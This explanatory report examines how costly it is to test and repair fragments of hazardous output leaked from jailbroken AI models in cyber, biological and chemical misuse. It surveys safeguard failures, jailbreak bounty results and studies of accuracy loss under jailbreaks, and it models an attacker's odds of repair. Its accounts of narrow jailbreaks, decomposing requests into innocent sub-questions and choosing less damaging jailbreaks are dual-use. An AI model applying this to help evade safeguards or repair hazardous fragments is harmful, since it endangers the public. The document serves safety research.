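# The Cost of Testing Leaked AI Output in Cyber, Biological and Chemical Misuse

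## What a leaked fragment is and why testing matters

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. Some people want to use those abilities to break into computers or make weapons, and the companies that run the models add safeguards to prevent this. The safeguards often fail in part. Someone who gets past them may get half an answer, a whole answer with mistakes, or a good answer to one small question of the fifty they had. A leaked fragment is any such piece of hazardous output.

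A fragment's value to its holder depends partly on how easily the holder can find out whether it works. The holder can test code by running it, but to test a laboratory procedure they have to buy materials, carry out the steps and wait, perhaps for weeks, and they may then learn only that something went wrong. The test cost is the money, time, skill and risk that testing involves.

### How developers guard a model, and how the guards fail

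The first safeguard is training. Developers have people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards answers that rate well, which for harmful requests are refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, treats this training as the first line of defence but acknowledges that it cannot yet prevent all misuse. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mention one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They attribute part of the problem to developers needing examples of a failure before they can train against it.

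Developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a project of the AI company Anthropic, one classifier reads the request. Another scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. Setting the threshold is a compromise between turning away chemistry students and letting more harmful answers through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut the share of ordinary traffic that such a system flags from 0.38% in the earlier work to 0.05%, but they still say that no defence is perfectly robust.

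Developers back up their classifiers with monitoring, reviewing past use for signs of misuse and closing the accounts responsible. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It issued the statement in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the government to force the model offline.

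These layers have different weaknesses, so an attacker who gets through usually gets only some of what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nobody got more than six answered in roughly full detail. They did get some harmful information, though. Some text also leaked because an engineering mistake let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

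Protection also varies widely by subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about five hours to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that even within one category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

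Some leaks are complete. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts from outside their reward programme completely broke one of their systems, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Most people who try probably lack the time or expertise for a complete break, so they tend to get only fragments.

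### Incomplete, faulty and narrow fragments

An incomplete fragment has steps missing, like a bread recipe that never mentions yeast. Classifiers that stop an answer halfway usually produce such fragments, because the user keeps whatever appeared on the screen before the cut. One missing step can make a procedure useless. When the UK AI Security Institute grades laboratory procedures written by AI models, a score below five out of ten means the procedure lacks at least one essential component and would not work.

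A faulty fragment has all its steps, but some are wrong, like a cake recipe with the oven set 100 degrees too hot. Jailbreaks cause some of these errors, because the contorted prompts and disguised answers that get past a classifier also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with harmless exam questions in graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another, on a test where blind guessing scores about 25%. The user cannot see this loss, because a wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may be a poor measure of the risk.

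A narrow fragment is complete and correct but covers only one task. It is as if someone planning a wedding dinner got an excellent recipe for shortcrust pastry and refusals for everything else. According to Anthropic, every safeguard now used in the industry is vulnerable to such narrow jailbreaks.

A fragment can be both narrow and faulty, but it helps to separate these defects because testing affects them differently. A test can expose a wrong step, which the holder then corrects. It can also show roughly where a missing step belongs, though somebody still has to supply it. When a fragment is narrow, a test confirms that the one piece works but doesn't help with the other forty-nine.

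However, narrow pieces can add up. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave a weak, unguarded model a set of hard questions about misuse, and it did little better than guessing. When it could also use a strong, guarded model's answers to innocent-looking sub-questions, its performance rose by 35%. They define misuse uplift as the capacity for harm that an attacker gains from a model beyond what their own knowledge and tools would give them. By that definition, a flawless answer provides no uplift if anybody could find it with a search engine, but a half-broken one might provide a lot if the attacker can fix it.

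### What a test costs

Test cost has five parts: the price of a test, the wait for a result, the skill needed to run it, how much the tester learns from a failure, and the tester's risk of being noticed or of being injured by the test.

Price and delay are the easiest to put numbers on. Running a short program costs almost nothing and takes seconds. *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (2025), an essay by Malina, a machine-learning engineer at a biotechnology company, gives typical figures for biology. A simple classroom-style experiment, making bacteria glow green, takes a few days and costs less than $100 if the equipment is already there. More interesting experiments take at least a week. In drug research with mice, a full cycle is nearly impossible to finish in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. Some biological tests are faster, and Malina mentions a company that sequences a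 small ring of DNA overnight for $15. The gap between software and biology therefore depends on the test.

Running a test and interpreting its result both take skill. Almost anyone can start a program, but work in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical material, depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A beginner who lacks it can follow a perfect procedure and still fail. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see carrying out complex procedures and getting equipment and regulated materials as serious obstacles for novices who want to make a weapon.

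How much a failed test reveals may well matter more than the test's price. Fault localisation means learning which step of a failed procedure was wrong. If a twenty-step procedure fails with a message that points to one step, the tester has one place to look, but without that message the fault could be in any of the twenty steps, or in the materials if they are also suspect.

Testing also differs in how much it exposes the tester to detection and injury. A person who runs code on their own computer attracts no attention and cannot get hurt, while someone testing a dangerous laboratory procedure has to obtain and handle dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues describe screening orders for synthetic DNA as one way to stop malicious buyers. In either field, going back to the model for help with a repair is also risky, because every new request passes through the classifiers and the monitoring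 again.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar list for AI training. It argues that AI learns a task more easily the more checkable the task is, and names five properties that make a task checkable: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely (low noise), and answers are easy to rank from better to worse. Speed and low noise correspond to delay and informative failure above. The ability to run many checks at once is worth adding to the earlier list, since somebody with a program can try a thousand variants overnight, far more than somebody with one incubator can. Danger to the tester is not on Wei's list, presumably because training an AI on puzzles poses no such danger.

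### One wrong step, in software and in a wet lab

Suppose a model gives somebody an answer in twenty steps, and step twelve contains a mistake.

Suppose first that the answer is a short program to add up a shop's sales from a spreadsheet, and that line twelve misspells a column name. When the user runs the program, it stops at once and shows an error message with the line number and the name it could not find. Messages and results returned this way are called execution feedback. The repair takes a minute and needs hardly any understanding, since the user can paste the message into another chatbot and ask what it means. Even when the message is less helpful, as Malina points out, a software engineer can start trying possible causes within minutes.

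An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that uses a software flaw to do something the system should forbid. Because it is also software, an attacker who has a private copy of the target can test it in the same way. Testing it on someone else's live system is much riskier. Programs also don't always show an error message when they fail. The sales program might have printed a wrong total without one, and the user would then need to know the right total from another source.

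Now suppose the twenty steps are a procedure for growing a harmless cell culture, and a quantity in step twelve is wrong. The cells do not grow, but the failure doesn't show which step caused it. In Malina's nearly identical example, the cause might be how the worker prepared the growth medium or when they added an ingredient, and finding it often takes several rounds of experiments, each lasting days and ruling out only one cause. At four days a round, testing six possible causes could take up to 24 days. The cause could also be small temperature differences inside the incubator or vibration from building work next door.

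The possible causes of a failure fall roughly into the recipe, the materials and the worker's technique, and professionals have trouble telling these apart even in harmless research with published methods. Laboratories that measure how long tiny roundworms live have repeatedly failed to reproduce one another's results, despite strenuous efforts to find out why. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* lists the usual explanations, including incomplete descriptions of the method, different reagents and differences in experimenters' technique. Three American laboratories then agreed on common protocols, and the differences between them became very small. Even so, *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (2025) reports that about 15% of the variation in results arose within each laboratory, possibly from factors that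 nobody has identified. According to the review of earlier work in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025), the experimenter is one of the most confounding influences in rodent experiments, and exactly how experimenters differ remains unknown.

These studies measure lifespan and behaviour in living animals, which vary a lot, so they probably overstate the noise in a procedure with a plain yes-or-no result. But they do show that in a noisy laboratory, unlike in software, a single failure does not establish that the recipe was wrong. The recipe may be fine and the tester unlucky, in which case "correcting" the recipe makes it worse.

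AI models might narrow this gap themselves. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures on paper. If safeguards didn't block it, good advice of that kind would leave fewer possible causes of failure to check, but the cells would take just as long to grow.

### Equal leaks, unequal harm

Two leaked fragments might be of equal quality, for example with nine in ten steps correct, but one is for an attack on software and the other is for a biological or chemical weapon. Does a leak do more harm when the fragment is easier to test?

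There is a decent argument that the difficulty of testing leaked output matters, and part of it comes from people who build safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert gets significant help with biological or chemical weapons only from a model that answers the vast majority of their questions accurately and in detail. Accuracy matters because non-experts typically cannot check scientific claims for themselves. If that is right, most fragments are of little use to a novice in a laboratory. But in a field where anyone can check an answer by running it, an attacker can tolerate a model that is wrong most of the time, as long as the wrong answers are easy to recognise and discard.

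All of this affects how likely a fragment is to become something that works, but not how much damage it would do. If one software fragment in ten became a working attack that did $1 million of damage, and one laboratory fragment in 100,000 became a working weapon that did $1 trillion, the expected damage per fragment would be $100,000 for software and $10 million for the laboratory. These figures are invented, and others could reverse the order, but they show that ease of testing alone doesn't determine which leak is worse. Software attacks can also do serious damage. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks (2026) lowers the score for capability gain when a user needs expert knowledge to tell good outputs from bad. But it allows a higher overall rating when a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is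 narrow or unreliable.

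## A model of the cost of repairing a flawed answer

Wei's verifier's law is the rule that AI learns a task more easily when its answers are easy to check. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores an AI model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns more when it gets a larger number of reliable scores per hour. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. By contrast, a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, takes a second to propose but years to check.

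Epp's *Winning the AI Cyber Race* applies the law to computer security and concludes that AI currently favours attackers. An attacker gets a yes-or-no check with no extra effort, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender watching a company's network for intruders has no such check. Epp imagines a detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If the network produces a million events a day and one in 100,000 is malicious, the defender gets about ten real alarms and 10,000 false ones daily. Saghir's *The verification asymmetry* gives a logical reason for the imbalance: one working exploit proves that a system has a flaw, but no finite number of tests proves that it has none.

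Epp's examples suggest that having a check matters more than whether the attacker or the defender has it. A Google system that reconstructs break-ins from log files, with nothing to confirm its conclusions, had a precision (the share of findings that are right) of about 12%. A Microsoft system that classifies Windows drivers, and must support each claim with output from an analysis tool, reached 98%. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Saghir points out that defenders can also use the attacker's check by attacking their own systems.

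### What carries over to a leaked answer

Verifier's law concerns training, but somebody holding a leaked fragment leaves the AI model as it is and uses tests to discard bad answers or replace bad parts. They also need only one success. A check that takes three weeks would be far too slow for training, but a patient person could run it 17 times in a year.

Most of Wei's five conditions still apply, though some for different reasons. One is that people agree on what a good answer is, and they mostly do for an exploit or a cell culture, because it either works or doesn't. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate where people disagree about the right answer, but that is more of a problem for grading essays. The speed of checks and the number that can run at once determine how much an AI model learns in training. For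 the holder of a fragment, they determine how many tests fit into the available money and time. Running twenty laboratory tests side by side takes no longer than running one, but it uses twenty sets of materials.

Low noise probably matters more to a person, who may have only four results, than to a training process, which can average over thousands of unreliable scores. The remaining condition, that answers are easy to rank, helps training because the model can learn from answers that are nearly right. A person benefits more from fault localisation, because they learn which part to replace.

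If Wei is right, AI models also become most accurate in the fields where tests are easy to run, so a leaked answer about software would tend to contain fewer errors to begin with.

### Many tries, with and without a checker

Experiments on repeated sampling, in which researchers put the same question to an AI model many times, show how much a checker helps without retraining the model. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used real bug reports from open-source software, where a project's own tests can check a proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try.

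Brown and colleagues also used a set of mathematics problems whose answers no program could check. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 tries, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But someone without the answer key has to choose one of those answers. When Brown and colleagues picked the most common answer, or used a separate AI model to score the answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. These AI models are weak by today's standards, but the comparison still holds, because the right answer was nearly always among those generated and the selection methods often failed to select it.

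Whether a better AI checker would solve this depends on the subject. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a score combined from many AI checkers picked the right answer to 86–93% of a set of mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, the same kind of score picked the right answer about 43% of the time, slightly worse than asking a single AI judge once. Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

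Checking also helps more on some tasks than on others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that AI models gained more from checking Sudoku and logic puzzles than from checking matrix multiplication, where a check takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that in difficult web research, confirming an answer usually took less work than finding it, and that the gap grew as the questions got harder.

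### Ten steps and a test

A small calculation shows how the cost of a test and the information in a failure combine. If an answer has n steps, and each step is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ.

Suppose first that a test shows only pass or fail, and the holder gets a completely new answer after each failure. Each test passes with probability pⁿ, so the expected number of tests is 1/pⁿ, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

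Now suppose that each failed test reveals the first wrong step. The holder replaces only that step, and the replacement is also right with probability p. Getting a step right takes 1/p versions on average, including the original, so each step causes an average of 1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p failures. Over n steps, and counting the final test that passes, the expected number of tests is 1 + n(1 − p)/p.

With ten steps and p = 0.7, the holder needs 35.4 tests on average when a test shows only pass or fail, and 5.3 when each failure shows the first wrong step. If a failure showed every wrong step at once, as some programming tools can, the average would be about 2.9.

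The gap widens quickly as procedures get longer. With twenty steps, the averages are 1,253 and 9.6 tests. The first figure grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the second grows linearly. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a generator that gets each of D symbols right half the time. Checking only complete strings takes an average of 2ᴰ × D calls to the generator, while checking each symbol as it appears takes an average of 2D. For ten symbols, those averages are 10,240 and 20 calls.

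Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the same effect in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a small AI model solve a disc-moving puzzle that takes more than a million moves, asking for one move at a time and repeating each request until one answer led the others by three votes. The final solution had no errors. They calculated that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps between checks, but only slightly faster than the length of the task if every step is checked. However, they gave the model the strategy in advance, and voting works only where the right answer is the most common one.

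The time that fault localisation saves a misuser depends on how long each test takes. At one minute per test, it cuts the total from about 35 minutes (35.4 tests) to about five (5.3 tests), a saving that hardly matters. At three weeks per test, it cuts the total from about two years (106 weeks) to less than four months (16 weeks). Many people would give up somewhere between four months and two years.

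The largest contrast is between five minutes for software with informative failures and two years for a laboratory with uninformative ones, a factor of about 200,000. Most of that difference in this example comes from the wait for each result, because three weeks is 30,240 times as long as a minute, while better feedback reduces the number of tests by a factor of only 6.7. With forty steps, feedback would matter more than the wait.

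### What a limited number of tests does

Most people can't keep testing until they succeed, and averages don't reflect this. If each test gives only a pass or a fail, and each attempt uses a fresh answer, someone who can run up to B tests succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴮ. The table applies this formula to a ten-step answer and also shows a separate case in which a failed test reveals the first wrong step. The two right-hand columns compare a fairly accurate answer with one that a safeguard, or the jailbreak itself, has made less accurate.

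| Tests available | What a failure shows | Success if each step is 90% likely to be right | Success if each step is 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Only that the answer failed | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | The first wrong step | 99% | 58% |
| 50 | Only that the answer failed | Nearly 100% | 76% |
| 1,000 | Only that the answer failed | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With five tests, raising accuracy per step from 70% to 90% increases the chance of success from 13% to 88%. With 1,000 tests, the same improvement makes practically no difference. Running 1,000 tests takes less than 17 hours if each takes one minute, but more than 57 years if each takes three weeks.

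Degrading a model's output protects mainly where tests are scarce. Where they are plentiful, the attacker only has to use some more computer time. Informative failures weaken the protection even when tests are few, raising the chance from 13% to 58% for the person with the 70% answer and five tests.

### When the worker may be at fault

So far in this model, a failed test has always meant a wrong answer. In a wet lab, it may mean that the worker made a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this weakens a failed test as evidence that the answer is wrong.

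Let r be the probability, before any test, that the recipe is right, and let e be the probability that the worker carries it out correctly. Assume that a wrong recipe always fails. After one failure, the probability that the recipe is right is

r(1 − e) / [r(1 − e) + (1 − r)].

A ten-step recipe has about a 35% chance of being correct (r = 35%) if each step is 90% likely to be correct. If the worker executes correctly 20% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the recipe is correct from 35% to 30%, so the worker has spent three weeks and learned almost nothing. If the worker executes correctly 99% of the time, the same failure lowers it to about 0.5%, and the worker can discard the recipe.

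The unskilled worker would need 21 failures in a row to reach the same confidence, which would take 63 weeks at three weeks per attempt. This is an underestimate because it assumes the failures are independent. Someone with a bad lab habit will repeat it, so further failures are even weaker evidence about the recipe.

Poor execution can also make a good answer fail. If the worker tries a new 70% answer each time and executes one attempt in five correctly, the average number of tests rises from 35.4 to 177, or about ten years at three weeks per test.

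Software tests can be unreliable too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bug reports they used came with tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. But a programmer who suspects this can run the test again a minute later.

### From repair to harm

In this model, the expected harm from a leaked fragment is R × S, where R is the chance that the holder repairs the answer before running out of money, time or secrecy, and S is the severity of the damage a working version would do. The harm that the leak adds is (R − B) × S, where B is the holder's chance of success without the fragment.

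The resource that runs out first limits the number of tests. Someone with money for 40 tests but time for five can run only five. In software, time may run out because the owner patches the flaw. Secrecy works differently because every test carries some risk of discovery. If that risk is 2% per test and nothing else limits testing, the holder of a ten-step answer with p = 0.7 succeeds 58% of the time with pass-or-fail tests, and 90% of the time if failures show the first wrong step, because the holder then needs fewer tests.

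The formula also gives an estimate of how much degrading an answer reduces harm. Lowering accuracy per step from 90% to 70% cuts R, and therefore expected harm, by about 85% with five pass-or-fail tests, but by almost nothing with 1,000.

The ten steps, the accuracies, the 20% worker, the three weeks and the risk of discovery are all assumed. The calculation helps show which quantities matter and in which direction, but it doesn't predict how long a real attack would take. Its simplifications can also change the answer.

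### Where the model can mislead

Generating new answers helps only if their errors differ from those in earlier answers. If an AI model gets 70% of steps right because it always gets the same three steps out of ten wrong, none of its new answers will pass, however many it generates.

Real errors lie somewhere between that and pure chance. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries each would solve 96% of them, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another AI model is a limited remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors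 on estimation questions overlapped so much that 30 answers from different models were worth fewer than two independent ones.

Repeated errors therefore make pass-or-fail testing much worse than the formula implies. They matter less to someone who learns which step is wrong, because that person can look the step up elsewhere instead of asking the AI model again.

A missing step is like a step that is always wrong, but it is harder to locate because an error report can at best point to a later step that failed as a result. If a classifier removes the same essential part of every answer, more tests won't recover it. By this reasoning, a safeguard that reliably withholds one essential step protects better than one that scatters random errors, provided the holder can't find the step elsewhere. Testing can also miss a gap entirely, just as a recipe tested on one loaf may lack instructions needed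 to bake 500.

The formula for informative failures also assumes that fixing one step doesn't affect the others. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on a task where this is false. In its railway puzzles, several cars move at once, so a piece of track that helps one car may block another. After a failed attempt, GPT-6.1 Terra saw images of what had gone wrong. Its first revision removed the visible fault in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 when it started afresh. But only 43 of those 175 revisions solved the puzzle, and the other 132 failed somewhere else. When the model was told only the type and place of the error, it solved 35.4% of puzzles within five attempts, no better than the 36.5% it solved with five fresh attempts. The detailed tests used only this one model, and on the hardest puzzles the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol eventually repaired 42% of its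 failed first answers. Still, where steps depend heavily on one another, knowing where the fault is may save far fewer tests than the formula predicts.

How hard a flawed answer is to repair also depends on who reads the error report. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that language models could fix a reasoning mistake if told where it was, but struggled to find it themselves. By 2026 the results depended on the subject. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on programming tasks within five attempts was 17 to 26 percentage points higher when it was told after each failure only that its code had failed than when the attempts were independent. It could apparently work out the reason on its own. On tasks requiring specialist knowledge, the same feedback added an average of one percentage point across six AI models.

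For those specialist tasks, Yen and colleagues also measured the share of initially missed requirements that the AI models later met. It was 34.4% when the models received only a verdict, 36.5% when they made fresh attempts, and 73.8% when they received criticism from an AI model that knew the grading criteria. Criticism from a model that didn't know the criteria was no better than a fresh attempt. Someone repairing a leaked answer is unlikely to have a critic who already knows what the right answer must contain.

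Human beginners have similar trouble. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), students who received a valid example of an input that broke their program were more likely to pass eventually, but they didn't need fewer submissions. The study suggests they lacked the debugging skill to use the example efficiently. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students who received feedback that diagnosed the problem made fewer attempts and finished faster, probably because the feedback helped them find the fault.

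Finally, a test can measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Detection* that automatically written test code for software flaws sometimes runs without touching the flaw. If wrong answers can pass, the chance of success in Iyengar's formula can't exceed the share of passing answers that are right, however many tests are run. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. For the ten-step answer, only 37% of passing answers would be right with p = 0.7, compared with 91% with p = 0.9.

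The assumed 5% is not extreme. On a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed between 1.5% and 31% of wrong programs, depending on which AI model wrote them. The stronger models' wrong programs passed more often, presumably because they were closer to being right. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong when a weak model had written them. Both results can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program that passed as a loss, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with free computing.

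This weakens the earlier conclusion about plentiful tests. If the tests are poor, degrading an answer can protect against misuse even when testing costs nothing, at least until the holder discovers the mistake. An attacker discovers it when an exploit that passed on a private copy fails on the real target, though the failed attempt may also get the attacker noticed. In a laboratory, the cheap measurement is often a stand-in for the property the worker cares about, so a false pass may go unnoticed for much longer.

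## Experiments on how accurate jailbroken answers are

The repair calculations assumed that 70% or 90% of an answer's steps were right. The true figure matters because testing is useful only if the answer contains mistakes. Several groups have tried to measure how many mistakes a jailbreak adds, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax".

Marking answers to dangerous questions takes rare expertise, and outside researchers seldom have a version of the same model without safeguards for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

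### Making models refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice biology questions, school mathematics problems and competition mathematics problems. They made Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse a subject either by giving them a standing instruction or by training them on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school problems to trigger the model's own safeguards, for example by changing a sum about apples to one about bombs. They also wrote versions about unicorns and other strange but harmless things, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form, so that a wrong answer to the bomb version was unlikely to be due to the strange wording alone.

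"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks and graded the answers for accuracy. It defines the jailbreak tax as (A₀ − A₁)/A₀, where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse.

Across five sets of questions, jailbroken models lost between almost none and 92% of their normal accuracy, with the largest losses in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. Reversing the refusal instruction did not lower its accuracy, so the refusals themselves had not damaged the model. The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%.

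The mistakes can be hard to spot. In one problem about a worker's pay rises, the right answer was 20 kilograms of goods. The jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but assigned some of the rises wrongly and answered 7.

An attacker might have to choose between a jailbreak that works often and one that leaves the answers intact. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found signs of this trade-off. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to lower the quality of answers from a model with no safeguards, so the loss must have come from the jailbreaks themselves. However, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

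### Newer models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy newer models lose when jailbroken. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked the models five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. To imitate an attacker trying different phrasings, the researchers asked the questions in ten ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak.

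The small Haiku 4.5 model lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, lost 7.7% on average at its maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. The table gives the accuracies behind these averages.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 (maximum thinking), normal | Opus 4.6 (maximum thinking), jailbroken |
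|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The cloning questions, which involve long, multi-step procedures, account for about two-thirds of Opus 4.6's remaining loss. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The cloning set is also small (the scores are consistent with 33 questions), so a few answers can shift the result.

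Zhu and colleagues traced much of the difference between models to comprehension. Many jailbreaks disguise the question, and weaker models often failed to work out what it was. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more.

This contradicts Nikolić and colleagues, who compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models did not lose less accuracy. One possible reason is that their models were all fairly weak. The largest scored 82.8% on biosecurity questions from the same collection, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study. The accuracy loss may start to shrink only above that level. The two studies also used different jailbreaks. Some of those that reduced accuracy most in the earlier study rewrote the request, and even an excellent model can't recover a detail that the rewrite drops.

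### Absolute loss, relative loss and the number of mistakes

The 33.1% and 7.7% are relative losses, meaning shares of the original accuracy. On the virology questions, for example, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 32.7%, an absolute loss of 15.2 percentage points and a relative loss of 31.7% (15.2 / 47.9). Averaged over all five sets, the absolute loss was 20.4 points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 points for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking.

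Someone who has to find the mistakes may care more about their number than about the relative loss of accuracy. On the graduate-level science questions, the jailbreaks raised Opus 4.6's share of wrong answers from 7.6% to 12.7%, and Haiku 4.5's from 35.4% to 60.9%, so both models made about 1.7 times as many mistakes as usual. The relative loss of accuracy was much smaller for Opus 4.6 (5.5%) than for Haiku 4.5 (39%) because Opus 4.6 made far fewer mistakes to begin with.

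A model can make many mistakes even when a jailbreak barely lowers its accuracy. Opus 4.6 got a third of the protocol questions wrong with or without a jailbreak.

### Attackers can choose their jailbreak

An average over 28 jailbreaks understates the accuracy a skilled attacker can get. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that damaged Claude Opus 4's answers by very different amounts, and saw the difference as a warning that attackers could probably find less damaging ones. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack of this kind, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past Anthropic's classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Versions that evaded the classifier more successfully did no more damage to the answers.

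Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past that classifier. One that often got past it reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Attackers who can't run the automated attack may therefore still get substantially less accurate answers from a well-guarded model.

Attackers can also switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to develop a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, meaning one that worked in every area tested. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI did not measure the accuracy of the answers, but it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two models with the weakest defenses, and an attacker could choose the one that reduced accuracy least.

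### Reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each set of questions required by comparing a model's scores when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first. Reasoning first raised scores by about one percentage point on biosecurity knowledge questions and 25 points on graduate-level science questions. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the knowledge questions and 21.8% on the science questions. They treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions, which also differed in other ways.

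They also ran a preliminary test on longer work. An AI agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals was given 30 open-ended biology tasks that required using tools and delegating to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, leaving about 35%. On the multiple-choice questions, Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking lost only about 11%.

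The 40% loss is a rough figure. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and the jailbreaks had been designed for single questions. The agents also often dropped the disguise that some of the jailbreaks required, so a real monitor would have caught much of the work. Attackers who adapted their methods to agents might lose less.

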